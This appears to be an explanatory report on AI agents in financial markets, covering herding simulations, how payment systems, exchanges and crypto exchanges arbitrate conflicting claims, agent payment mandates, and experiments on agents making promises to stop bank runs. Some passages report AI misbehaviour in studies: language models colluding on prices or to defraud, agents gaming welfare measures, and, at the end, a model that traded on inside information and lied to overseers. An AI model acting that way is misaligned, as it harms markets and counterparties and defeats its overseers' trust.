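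The main limit of these simulations is that the programs practise for a very long time in a market whose rules never change. Real markets change, rivals replace their programs, and new firms enter when profits are high. Language models may need less practice. Anand and colleagues cite an experiment by Sara Fish and co-authors in which language models learned to keep prices high when setting them for competing sellers. Those models were selling goods rather than securities, but market makers face a similar choice.

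*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) covers a cruder form of collusion, in which language-model agents work together to defraud others on a simulated social platform. Its benchmark follows frauds from public posts to private conversations. This is useful for studying organised scams, but it doesn't show whether honest firms' trading agents would come to collude without being told to.

### From the laboratory to a real market

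None of these studies shows how often AI agents would run, herd or collude in practice. The groups are small: 8 traders, 30 fund investors, or 400 agents in the largest simulated market. An agent that can see seven other traders may reason about each of them, whereas in a market with millions of participants it sees only a price. The researchers also designed the markets and set the payoff for each action. In Anand and colleagues' fund, a redemption always costs the same amount of assets, so the market's liquidity cannot vanish as it did in May 2010. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which reports further simulations, explicitly warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

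Prompts are a harder problem, because nobody knows which wording is realistic. Removing the word "fund" changed how many agents left, and telling agents when it helps to copy others made previously independent agents start following them. A bank's real instructions would be longer, confidential and different from its competitors'. Experiments can show which instructions are dangerous, but not how many firms use them.

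The models also go out of date before the research is finished. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and the Claude models in Hansen and Lee's study all date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Better models may make fewer mistakes, as the test with reversed colours suggests. But if more capable models also act more alike, progress could reduce individual errors while increasing herding.

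Studies of trading performance measure one system's profit at prices it usually cannot affect, so they do not show what a thousand similar systems would do to those prices. Many are also weak tests of profit. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems tested in simulated or live trading and found explicit trading costs reported for only 47. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) checked eight systems against five basic standards, such as testing on data from after the model's training and covering both rising and falling markets, and found that none met more than two. One system's reported 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss when other researchers included costs and chose a slightly different period.

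Project Logos, the simulation that central banks are building with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), may provide better evidence. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), it will compare asset managers based on language models with others that follow fixed rules, under the same conditions. This should help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the market's design. The central banks want to know how the AI managers interpret information, how they respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. In June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and had published no results on the project's page.

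Nagaraj and Lee point out that no experiment has tested their assumption that agents watch each other more closely in a crisis. This would not be hard to test. Hansen and Lee's eight traders could play the same game twice, once in a calm market and once after a crash, with signals of the same quality. If the agents copied each other more after the crash, the low rates of herding measured so far would be a poor guide to how agents behave in a crisis.

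## Who settles conflicting claims between automated financial systems today?

Each payment system, exchange, clearing house and card network has its own arbitration mechanism, meaning a rule, program or body that decides between the conflicting claims or instructions of two automated systems. No single body does this for all of them. Nearly all of these mechanisms are older than AI agents, and some decide far faster than others.

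| Conflict | Who or what decides | How fast | Can anyone undo the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' payments wait for each other | The payment system's program | Seconds or minutes | No |
| A bank sends money by mistake | The recipient, then a court | Days to years | Only with a new payment |
| A trade goes through at an absurd price | Exchange officials | Usually the same day | Sometimes, on appeal |
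| A clearing house member cannot cover its losses | The clearing house, under published rules | Hours or days | Rarely |
| Banks disagree on whether a borrower has defaulted | A committee of banks and investors | Days or weeks | Rarely |
| A card purchase goes wrong | The banks involved, then the card network | Weeks or months | Yes, the buyer can get the money back |
| A crypto trader cannot cover a loss | The exchange's program | Seconds | No |

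### Stuck payments and mistaken ones

Suppose Bank A owes Bank B 10, B owes Bank C 10, and C owes A 10, but each bank has only 1 in its account. If the payment system settles one payment at a time, nothing moves, because no bank can send 10. If it settles all three at the same instant, each bank ends with

1 − 10 + 10 = 1.

The banks have settled payments of 30 with 3 of cash, without any lending. The central bank systems for large sterling and euro payments run programs that search the queue during the day for sets of payments that can settle together this way. A set can go through if it would leave no bank with a balance below zero.

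The method fails if Bank B owes C 12, because B would end at −1. The economists Morten Bech and Kimmo Soramäki call this a *deadlock*, and reserve *gridlock* for queues that simultaneous settlement can clear. Resolving a deadlock requires new cash, in this case 1 for B.

The program has to choose between claims if B owes 10 to A as well as 10 to C. B cannot pay both because its balance would fall to −9. The program can settle either the two payments between A and B, worth 20, or the circle of three, worth 30. It settles the circle if its rule is to maximise value, but it might settle the pair if its rule is to follow the order of arrival, in which case C gets nothing for now. Both rules are defensible, and the banks accept one when they join. They can usually also mark payments as urgent, which leaves part of the decision with the sender.

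A netting program treats every instruction in the queue as valid. If Bank A's agent submits a £50 million payment twice because a confirmation was late, the program will settle both. It also covers only its own queue, so a sterling payment can't offset one in euros. CLS, a settlement system for currency trades, does link currencies. It pays out both sides of a trade or neither, but only for firms that have accepted its rulebook.

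Once bank A's duplicate £50 million payment to bank B settles, it is final. In Britain, regulations from 1999 protect transfers in designated systems even if the sender goes bankrupt. The rule exists because B may already have used the money to pay C, and reversing the first payment would disrupt the payments that followed. Finality determines who holds the money now, but the banks and the courts decide who should have it. If B doesn't return the money voluntarily, A has to sue. In the meantime, A is short of cash for the afternoon.

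A lawsuit over a mistaken payment can take years. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pass on about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million because staff had chosen the wrong settings in its loan software. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and in February 2021 a judge ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2022. No AI was involved, and everyone knew by the next day that the payment was a mistake.

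### Trades that an exchange cancels

Unlike payment systems, stock exchanges can cancel a completed transaction. US exchanges have rules for "clearly erroneous" trades, those at prices far from any sensible value. A firm normally has to complain within 30 minutes. An exchange official then decides, and the loser can appeal to a panel.

After trading had finished on 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, chose the threshold for cancelling trades. They set it at 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price. If a share had cost $100 at 2:40, a purchase at $39 was cancelled but one at $41 stood. Many firms later complained to the regulators' staff that the process was not transparent.

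The complaint matters beyond fairness because the same uncertainty can keep buyers out of a falling market. Suppose a firm buys that $100 share for $38 and soon sells it for $60. If both trades stand, it makes $22. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold a share it doesn't own and must buy one at the recovered price, say $95, so it loses $35. With a probability *q* of cancellation, buying is worthwhile only if

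22(1 − *q*) > 35*q*, that is, *q* < 0.39.

A firm that sees an even chance that its trade will be cancelled should stay out of the market, even though its purchase would have helped to stop the fall in prices. In September 2010 the SEC approved preset thresholds for cancelling trades, such as 30% for events affecting more than 20 stocks. An agent can include a published threshold in its calculations, but on 6 May 2010 it would have had to guess the threshold.

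Despite fixed thresholds, some exchanges still have discretion to cancel trades. In March 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled in a few hours, to over $100,000 a tonne. The exchange cancelled that morning's trades, worth about $12 billion, because it feared that the resulting margin calls would bankrupt several members. The trades did not involve typing errors, and the buyers had intended to make them. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued for a combined total of more than $470 million. They lost in 2023 and again on appeal in 2024.

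An exchange can rule only on its own trades. A fund might buy cheap shares in New York and sell index futures in Chicago as a hedge. If the New York exchange cancels the share purchase, the fund still owes whatever it loses on the futures, even though both exchanges applied their rules correctly.

### Who pays when a clearing member defaults

When a member of a clearing house defaults, the traders on the other side still expect their money. If closing the defaulter's positions leaves a loss, the clearing house's rulebook has already set the order in which parties must cover it.

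| Source of money | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulter's margin | 60 | 60 |
| Defaulter's share of the default fund | 10 | 10 |
| Clearing house's own capital | 5 | 5 |
| Other members' shares of the default fund | 40 | 25 |

The other members lose 25 because of a firm they may never have traded with. If the loss were 130, it would use up the whole 115 and leave 15 uncovered. The clearing house could then ask members for more, or pay traders who made gains only part of what it owes them. Members accepted all of this when they joined.

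In September 2018, Einar Aas, a Norwegian power trader, defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm. The loss exceeded his collateral by €114 million, of which the other members paid €107 million. The order in which parties would cover the loss was clear, but people still had to decide when to declare the default and whom to invite to bid for his positions. Nasdaq drew criticism for inviting only a few firms, because more bidders might have reduced the loss. Chitra (2025) notes in *Autodeleveraging* that clearing houses generally allocate such losses manually and that disputes go through the legal system.

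### Committees and card networks

Credit default swaps are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, so two banks on opposite sides of one have an incentive to disagree about whether a default has happened. Since 2009, regional committees organised through the industry body ISDA have settled the question for the whole market. Under the original rules, each committee had ten dealer votes and five investor votes, and questions that did not reach 80% agreement went to outside experts.

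In March 2012 the European committee ruled that Greece's debt restructuring counted as a default, and the ruling applied to thousands of contracts between firms worldwide. The standard contract makes the committee's rulings binding, so they reach more institutions than any other mechanism described here. But the committee answers only a few questions that lawyers wrote in advance, and its members may work for firms that stand to gain or lose from the answer.

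Card networks also bind institutions that have no contract with each other. A customer who never received her order complains to the bank that issued her card, which reclaims the money from the shop's bank through a chargeback. The shop can send evidence that it delivered, and if the banks still disagree, Visa or Mastercard decides and charges the loser a fee. Customers often have about 120 days to complain. Since 2018 Visa has run automatic checks on many fraud and authorisation disputes and used the results to assign liability, so a program already does part of the arbitration.

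Most bank transfers have no equivalent of the chargeback process for card payments. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse victims of many payment scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. That rule covers deception, but not an agent that buys the wrong thing. An agent told to minimise fees might pay by a cheaper method than a card and lose its owner's right to a chargeback without the owner noticing.

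### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Crypto exchanges have gone furthest in letting a program allocate losses. On 10 October 2025, at 4:50 p.m. in New York, President Trump escalated the trade dispute with China by announcing a 100% tariff increase in a post. Traditional markets had already closed, as White points out in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*, but crypto markets never close. Exchanges forcibly closed positions worth $19.2 billion, according to a count by the data firm CoinGlass that the crypto news company Blockworks cites. That was over $9 billion more than in any earlier episode.

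Most of this trading uses *perpetual futures*, contracts without an end date that let people bet on a coin's price with far more money than they put up. A trader with $1,000 and leverage of ten can hold a position worth $10,000. If the price falls 9%, the exchange tries to sell the position while some of the $1,000 is left. But if the price falls so fast that the sale happens 12% down, the loss is $1,200. The trader's $1,000 is gone, and the exchange is $200 short of the $1,200 it owes to traders who bet on a fall.

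Exchanges have several ways to deal with a losing position before they close profitable ones. On Hyperliquid, a large exchange that runs on a public blockchain, the system first tries to sell the position on the open market. According to OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*, a backstop fund takes over the position if that fails and the trader's collateral has dropped below two thirds of the required minimum. If the fund can't absorb the losses, the exchange uses *auto-deleveraging*, in which its program closes profitable positions on the other side and their owners forgo part of their gains.

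The program needs a rule for whose position to close. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) describes the usual rule, which BitMEX introduced and Binance and Hyperliquid also use. It ranks traders by percentage profit multiplied by leverage and closes the highest-ranked positions first. An alternative takes the same fraction of profit from every winner. In this simplified example, two winners must cover the missing $200.

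| | Profit | Leverage | Score | Loss under ranking | Loss under equal fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trader X** | $600 (60%) | 2 | 1.2 | $0 | $120 |
| **Trader Y** | $400 (40%) | 10 | 4.0 | $200 | $80 |

Trader Y made less money but pays for everything, because she took more risk. Chitra proves that equal fractions are the fairest method by his definition, but estimates that over 95% of perpetual trading happens on exchanges that use the ranking rule. He also proves that no rule can fully protect solvency, the exchange's revenue and fairness to traders at once. A rule that makes winners pay also gives traders a reason to take larger risks if they know that others will cover their losses.

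FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that some of the best-hedged traders lost all or part of their protection on 10 October when exchanges closed their winning bets. A trader might put up 20, bet 100 on one coin rising and bet 100 on another falling. If both coins drop 15%, she loses 15 on the first bet and gains 15 on the second, so she still has 20. If the exchange then closes her winning bet and the first coin keeps falling, she has no gain to offset the loss. After losing another 15 she has 5 left, and the exchange may close her remaining bet too. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns in *Gone in 60 Seconds* that a perfectly hedged portfolio can be liquidated in this way.

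The problem is worse if the two bets are on different exchanges. A program at Hyperliquid records a large profit on a falling coin but has no data on the matching loss at Binance. FTI Consulting also says that Binance closed some positions only because prices on its own market had fallen below those elsewhere. Binance later chose to compensate users about $283 million for such price gaps, but this did not reopen anyone's position.

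Hyperliquid's program closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra compared this with the minimum needed to cover the losses and concluded that the winners had given up $45 million to $51.7 million too much, corresponding to about $650 million of positions, or just under a third of the total closed.

Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report* says Hyperliquid's Jeff Yan accused Chitra of spreading lies and disputed the account of the backstop fund, but did not directly answer the claim of inefficiency. Some of Yan's supporters alleged that investments in competitors had biased the analysis. Yan had argued earlier that auto-deleveraging made users hundreds of millions of dollars overall, because it closed bets on falling prices at good moments. That could be true, since prices bounced back and those bets would have lost some of their gains. Both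 could be right, because Yan was comparing the closures with no closures at all, while Chitra was comparing them with fewer closures. An average gain does little for a hedged trader whose other position failed after the closure.

The better defence of auto-deleveraging is that without it, the exchange might go bankrupt or have to take back profits that traders had already counted as theirs. Doug Colkitt, a crypto developer, told Blockworks that "eventually you need a way to shut down the entire casino". This justifies having such a rule, but not closing more positions than necessary.

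Hyperliquid's rules and trading records are public, so outside researchers can reconstruct each closure. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that nobody outside Binance can fully audit its decisions, so Chitra's finding that Binance overused the mechanism even more than Hyperliquid should be treated with caution. Either way, the closures are irreversible, and traders who object can only sue or leave. By late November 2025, Hyperliquid had lost nearly half its open positions while competitors recovered, and some commentators blamed its aggressive closures. The timing fits, though traders may have left for other reasons.

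These programs followed fixed formulas and were not AI agents, but the episode is still useful evidence about fast arbitration. The exchanges stayed solvent, while many people with sensible positions bore losses that a slower process might have spread more carefully.

### What an AI agent's mandate proves

Payments by AI agents create a new kind of dispute, over whether the agent did what its owner wanted. Companies have concentrated on recording the owner's instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, does this with *mandates*, which are digitally signed records that nobody can secretly alter. If the owner is present, she signs the exact basket and price. Otherwise, she signs an *intent mandate* in advance, which lets the agent buy within limits such as a maximum price or a deadline. Another record shows the card network and the bank that an agent took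 part and whether a person was present.

The card networks have similar schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop recognise an approved agent by its digital signature, and Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a code tied to a particular agent. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, which sends the user's original instructions through the payment network with the transaction. The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be ‘let loose’ on customers’ life savings* says the aim is to make it possible to assign liability.

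At a conference in Singapore in November 2026, the moderator asked Mastercard's Richard Wormald who pays when an AI agent books a flight from the wrong airport. Wormald answered that merchants generally bear liability for online purchases, and that agents may eventually have to take on some of it.

- The owner asked for a flight from Heathrow, and the agent booked Heathrow, but the airline issued a ticket from Luton. The mandate shows that the airline is at fault.
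- The owner asked for Heathrow and the agent booked Luton. The mandate shows that the agent is at fault, but its maker may not be a party to the card network's rules, so a chargeback would take the money from an airline that did nothing wrong.
- The owner asked for "a cheap flight from London" and the agent booked Luton at 5:40 a.m. The mandate records the words perfectly and settles nothing.

AP2 provides evidence for whoever decides such cases under the payment network's existing rules, but it does not create a new body to decide them. The evidence is better than relying on arguments about what someone typed weeks earlier, but it can't determine who pays when no rule covers that.

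The law does not yet provide a rule for settling conflicting claims between automated financial systems. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) states that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent has legal personality. The law firm adds that several parties may control one payment, such as the digital wallet provider and whoever set the mandate, and that nobody has settled how to divide responsibility among them.

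Existing consumer rules mostly ask whether the customer authorised a payment. In Britain, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. This test is hard to apply when an agent exceeds its instructions, because the customer authorised the agent but perhaps not the purchase. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, argues that the rules on consent and liability need updating for this reason. In the United States, if a customer gives someone else access to her account, federal rules generally treat that person's transfers as authorised until she tells the bank that they no longer are. It is unclear whether software counts as "someone else".

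Some banks are using contracts to assign responsibility for AI agents' mistakes. Wells Fargo and Citi have said that customers who let an agent into their accounts accept responsibility for its mistakes, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026). JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted agents, according to an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*.

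A bank cannot easily pass on responsibility for its own agents. Leong Yung Chee, chief financial officer of the Singapore bank UOB, said that if a bank's AI gives bad advice, the customer will sue the bank and not the software company. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA's November 2026 guidance likewise holds the regulated firm and its senior managers responsible, whether they built or bought the system. The FCA also told firms to weigh their liabilities before accepting payments from agents.

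These positions conflict when both sides use agents. Suppose a bank's agent describes a savings account ambiguously, and a customer's agent moves £20,000 into it, thinking the money can be withdrawn at any time. The bank's terms make the customer responsible for her agent's mistake, while the regulator holds the bank responsible for what its own agent wrote. Neither rule covers how to split the loss.

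### No known arbiter between AI systems

None of these mechanisms is a standing arbiter between the AI systems of different institutions. Some can handle a dispute that an agent started, because they apply to the payment, trade or contract regardless of what produced it. A court can hear any such case, since the parties are the companies that own the systems. But a court rules after the damage is done, and two agents can exchange hundreds of instructions before anyone contacts a lawyer.

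Officials still treated the question as open in 2026. In March the FCA said it would consider whether agents' payments need new or changed regulation, which Payment Expert (2026) called its most concrete commitment on the subject yet. By October, according to Legal 500, it was planning to work with industry and AI companies on a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Business Quarter reports that in November the FPC still considered accountability, liability and compensation unresolved. Breeden has said that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents, and that having a person approve everything they do is unlikely to be realistic. Singapore's central bank plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help banks establish whom they are dealing with.

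This is good evidence that no public body has general authority over such disputes. Institutions would have to know about such a body to use it, and regulators would be unlikely to describe the questions as unresolved if it already answered them. It is much weaker evidence that no private arrangements exist. Two banks could agree by contract that a particular program settles conflicts between their treasury agents, and nobody else would need to know. Commercial arbitration is also often confidential. A search of public documents could find one of these arrangements, but it could not rule them out.

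A private agreement between two banks would not cover a conflict that falls under several rulebooks. Suppose a fund's agent sells shares for 50 million, borrows against the expected proceeds, and uses the loan to pay a margin call. An hour later the exchange cancels the sale as erroneous. The margin payment is final, the lender wants its money back, and the fund again owns the shares, which it may only be able to sell at a much lower price. The exchange, the payment system and the clearing house each followed its own rules, and none has the authority to change what the others did.

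## Could AI agents settle conflicts among themselves?

AI agents can settle some conflicts among themselves in simulations, where they have stopped many bank runs by promising to leave their money in the bank. But in the most relevant test so far, a program made those promises impossible to break, and no such program covers all the institutions that a real run would involve. The experiments are therefore more useful for showing which promises work, and how early agents have to make them, than for showing whether agents could stop a real run.

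### A bank that fails although it could survive

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, by Zhenhao Fu, Ruipeng Xu and Qibing Ren, describes FRAIL, a September 2026 simulation that puts language models into three financial situations. In the bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. In debt rollover, eight creditors have lent to one borrower, and each chooses whether to demand repayment or extend the loan when it falls due. In crowdfunding, a project needs pledges from 14 of 15 backers by a deadline. The researchers tested seven models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and ran five episodes for each combination of model, situation and rules. In each episode, the same model played every role.

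The simulated bank owes depositors 15. It has 1.125 in cash, plus long-term assets that will be worth about 17 if it keeps them but less than 13 if it sells them at once. A depositor who withdraws gets back 1 for every unit deposited. One who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives and at most about 0.84 if it fails, so staying makes sense only if she thinks the chance of survival is nearly 60% or higher. The bank can pay out 8.48, or 57% of all deposits, before it becomes insolvent.

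The bank failed in 77% of episodes and the borrower in 83%, though both would have survived if everyone had stayed. Crowdfunding failed in only 23%, because a backer who hesitates can still pledge later, whereas a withdrawal forces the bank to sell assets at a loss.

The design of the experiment probably made runs more likely. The models did not choose to stay or withdraw. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the program then drew the outcome at random. A depositor who reports 7% sounds calm, but the chance that she leaves at some point in 12 rounds is

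1 − 0.93¹² ≈ 58%,

which on average is just enough to sink the bank if all 15 depositors report the same. The models did not know how many rounds there would be. Their instructions also reminded them that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of elevated risk. So the 77% is a poor estimate of how often real agents would run, although the depositors did become more nervous over time, with their average probability of withdrawing rising towards 53%.

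### Three kinds of promise

Fu, Xu and Ren then let the agents make promises, under three sets of rules. In the bank run, they worked as follows.

With *paid promises*, the bank offers chosen depositors a bonus for leaving their money in the bank for a set time. A depositor who accepts cannot change her mind, and she gets the bonus only if the bank survives. The bank must count every promised bonus as a debt.

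With *central agreements*, the bank asks depositors to stay but pays nothing. Those who sign can see how much money the agreement covers, and the bank can show a certified total to everyone else. A depositor who wants to leave must give one round's notice.

Depositors can organise themselves into *coalitions*. Joining one locks a depositor's money and shows her true balance to the other members, who can vote to reveal the group's total to outsiders. Leaving takes three rounds, and members who leave cannot rejoin.

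The table shows in how many of 35 episodes each situation ended well.

| Rules | Bank survives | Borrower repays everyone | Project launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Paid promises | 19 | 18 | 34 |
| Central agreements | 25 | 22 | 30 |
| Coalitions | 26 | 20 | 30 |

Coalitions cut the failure rate in bank runs from 77% to 26%, while central agreements did best in debt rollover. The timing of the loans may explain the difference. With the study's numbers, the borrower becomes insolvent at once if both creditors whose loans fall due in the first round demand repayment. A borrower that runs the agreement can approach those two directly, whereas a coalition depends on them choosing to join. The study did not test this explanation.

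Paying for promises worked less well than asking for them, except in crowdfunding, where paid promises led to the most launches. In the bank run, the bank made few offers because it was already in danger and each bonus would add to its debts. Depositors committed an average of 8.9 with paid promises, 10.2 with central agreements and 11.9 with coalitions.

Agents in the successful episodes tended to commit money early. When they had committed more than 45% of the money at some point in the first three rounds, 82% of episodes ended well, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. In the bank run, this is largely because the bank fails only if more than 8.48 is withdrawn. Once depositors have locked up the other 6.52, about 43% of the total, the bank survives even if everyone else withdraws. In the coalition episodes, depositors locked up an average of 6.35 in the first round. The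 remaining depositors then had little reason to run, and those outside the coalition put their chance of withdrawing at about 20%.

A promise can therefore stop a run without every customer's agreement, which matters because a real bank could never get an answer from all of them. A bank with worse assets or less cash would need more of its deposits locked.

### What FRAIL leaves unproven

The ranking of the three arrangements is much less certain than their overall benefit. Coalitions beat central agreements in the bank run by one episode in 35. Those 35 episodes are also weaker evidence than 35 independent tests would be, because each model tended to behave the same way every time. Under coalition rules, five models saved the bank in all 25 of their episodes, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra saved it in 1 of 10. When the researchers gave the bank worse finances, Terra's coalitions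 saved it in 3 of 5 episodes instead of none, but five episodes are too few to tell whether that improvement was chance.

The promises also came with better information. Agents could receive certified messages before deciding whether to withdraw, whereas without the promises they saw only the bank's figures from the previous round. Fu, Xu and Ren acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of this information from that of the promises. Part of the benefit may also come from removing the random draws, since the program set a committed depositor's chance of withdrawing to zero.

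That program is the largest departure from reality. No agent could break a promise, lie about its balance or claim that others had signed when they had not. The depositors also had no other use for their money, while some real depositors would have rent or wages to pay. The bank was also always worth saving. If its loans had gone bad, an arrangement that kept depositors in place so effectively would have trapped them in a failing bank.

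### Mediators and contracts

FRAIL never put different models in the same episode, although the customers of a real bank would use many. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did mix them. It had six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by letting the others down. Without help, all the recent models nearly always let the others down. *CoopEval* then added four kinds of help: repeated play with the same partner, a record of each player's past behaviour, contracts, and mediators.

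A mediator is a third party to which players can delegate their decisions. It publishes in advance what it will do in every case, depending on which players delegate. In the version of the bond example where a fund that sells alone gets 12, the two funds get 10 each if both hold and 4 each if both sell, but each prefers to sell whatever the other does. A mediator could promise to hold for both funds if both delegate, but to sell for a fund that delegates alone. If Fund A delegates and Fund B sells, the mediator sells for A too, and each gets 4. Fund B would have got 10 by delegating, so it no longer gains by selling. This requires both funds to trust the mediator, though not each other.

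A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose the funds agree that if one sells while the other holds, the seller pays the holder 5. Holding is then the better choice whatever the other fund does. It earns 10 rather than 7 if the other fund holds, and 5 rather than 4 if the other fund sells.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which proposal to use. On a scale from 0 (nobody cooperates) to 100 (everybody does), the average score was 7 without help, 23 to 32 with a record of past behaviour, 59 with repeated play, 70 with mediators and 80 with contracts. The two weakest models often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. This would matter in finance, because some firms will use older or cheaper agents than others.

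Contracts worked best in CoopEval, while paid promises were the least helpful to the bank in FRAIL. The difference is probably due to who pays. In CoopEval the players pay each other, so the total stays the same, but in FRAIL the money comes from the bank that everyone is worried about. This suggests that the other depositors or an outside fund would be better placed than the bank to pay for promises.

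### How bankers have done it

FRAIL's coalitions have a precedent in American banking panics before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914. Banks in New York and other cities belonged to local clearing houses, which were then associations for settling cheques, not central counterparties as they are today. Gary Gorton describes their role in a panic in *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States* (1985). A member short of cash pledged some of its loans to a committee and received certificates, which the other members accepted in place of cash. If the bank failed and the pledged loans did not cover its certificates, all the members shared the loss. The clearing house also stopped publishing each bank's figures and released only the total, so depositors could not tell which banks were weakest.

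Unlike FRAIL's depositors, those banks could inspect one another's books and expel a member that misbehaved. But they protected only members, and the run at the centre of the panic of 1907 struck Knickerbocker Trust, a large New York firm outside the clearing house.

Central agreements resemble a creditor standstill, in which lenders agree for a limited time not to demand repayment while they study the borrower's finances. INSOL International, an association of insolvency professionals, publishes principles for standstills, but they are not law. In December 1997, South Korea nearly ran out of foreign currency because foreign banks would not renew short-term loans to its banks. It would have been reckless for any bank to wait alone, so a standstill required officials who could contact all of them. Officials in the United States, Europe and Japan pressed the largest lenders to wait, and the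 following month the lenders agreed to exchange more than $20 billion of these loans for longer ones with a government guarantee.

### Linking the authorities' AI to the firms'

Danielsson and Uthemann propose a faster version of those telephone calls. A central bank would have its own AI system, linked directly to those of private firms and other authorities. The bank could use it to query the firms' systems on how they would respond to a shock or a rescue measure, add up the answers, send back the total and query them again.

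Suppose prices fall and the firms' systems answer that they would sell 10 billion between them. Told of this total, they raise it to 16 billion, because each 1 billion of expected sales by others leads to another 0.6 billion. The next answers are 19.6 billion and 21.8 billion, and they settle at

10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25 billion.

The first answer was far too low because no firm had allowed for the others' reactions. The central bank could then ask how the total would change if it offered to lend. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, but Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI links to be faster, to allow more than two rounds and to burden firms less.

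The proposal has two weaknesses that the paper does not discuss. A system may answer a hypothetical question differently from how it would act, particularly if its owner gains by appearing calm. Asking the question also conveys information. If the central bank asks what firms would do if a certain bank failed, their systems may conclude that the bank is in trouble. The central bank could hide its concern by routinely asking about many banks, but only if it started well before a crisis.

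### Giving agents public goals

Another approach is to change the goals that firms give their agents. In an April letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) said the Bank of England's work on simulated herding could explore how agents' objectives should take account of public policy. In her June speech, she still presented this as a question for research.

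The original game, in which a lone seller gets 6, shows what such a goal could do. A fund that cares only about its own payoff holds if it thinks the other will hold with a probability above 50%. Now suppose its agent also gives some weight *w* to the other fund's payoff. With the payoffs from that game, holding is better if

*p* > (4 − 2*w*) / (8 + 8*w*).

The threshold falls from 50% to 37.5% when *w* is 0.2, and to 25% when *w* is 0.5. Even a modest public goal would therefore let funds keep holding despite much more doubt.

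But a fund with such an agent loses more when it is wrong about the others, and its investors may object. Tewolde and colleagues simulated what happens when users switch to the models that earn the most. Without contracts or other help, the more cooperative models fell out of use. With contracts, mediators or repeated play, cooperation rose to nearly 100%. Public goals would therefore probably have to be compulsory, or be paired with an arrangement that makes cooperation profitable.

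A regulator would also need to measure the public goal, and agents can exploit a measure. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) summarises an experiment in which agents cooperated more when they received four measures of the group's welfare as well as their own reward. The same research identified ways for agents to improve those measures without making anyone better off. For example, an agent scored on how little it sells in a falling market could sell just before the market meets the definition of falling.

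### Who would enforce the promises?

Suppose a Singapore fund's agent promises a London bank that it will leave £50 million on deposit for a week, then withdraws the money the next day. The bank can sue, but the bank may collapse before any court hears the case. The fund may also argue that its agent had no authority to make the promise, and few firms give their agents that authority today.

Whoever holds the asset could enforce the promise instead. The London bank can turn the money into a one-week fixed deposit when the agent agrees, and the fund then cannot withdraw it from Singapore or anywhere else. A securities depository could lock a bond in the same way. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, Denton (2025) argues more broadly for using financial infrastructure to control AI agents, because it offers practical and reversible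 chokepoints. Reversibility is important if an agent has made a promise by mistake.

This covers promises not to act, but a promise to lend or buy is harder to enforce unless the money is already set aside. Even with a lock, a fund that has promised to keep a bond can bet against it with a derivative, which may push the price down almost as much as a sale.

### Is an agreement not to sell legal?

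Competition law in the United States, the European Union and Britain restricts agreements between competitors, and even exchanging information can break it. In 2021 the European Commission found that traders at seven banks had run a cartel in government bonds, partly by sharing prices and trading plans in chatrooms. Agents that tell each other how much they intend to sell could look much like those traders. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the cooperation they encourage can turn into collusion that harms others.

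The risk depends on who makes the promise and who loses money because of it. A customer who promises her bank to leave money on deposit has an ordinary savings contract. Creditors commonly agree to a standstill when rescuing a company in debt. Funds that agree among themselves to hold a bond are in a weaker position, because their agreement keeps the price up for buyers. They could argue that they are preventing a fire sale, but a cartel could make the same claim, and it is hard to tell during a crash what the right price is.

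The most promising answer is for a public authority to write the rules. It could open the arrangement to every firm, let it start only under severe stress, limit it to a few hours and keep a record of every message. This would make abuse easier to detect, though lawmakers might still have to grant an explicit exemption. The rules would not cover agents that learn to hold back without exchanging any messages.

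### Would agents disclose their positions?

A fund that reveals it may soon have to sell gives others a reason to sell first. FRAIL's depositors had little to lose by showing their balances, because all of them had roughly the same amount. Agents may also lie. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment in which a language model, told to make profits and obey securities law, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers.

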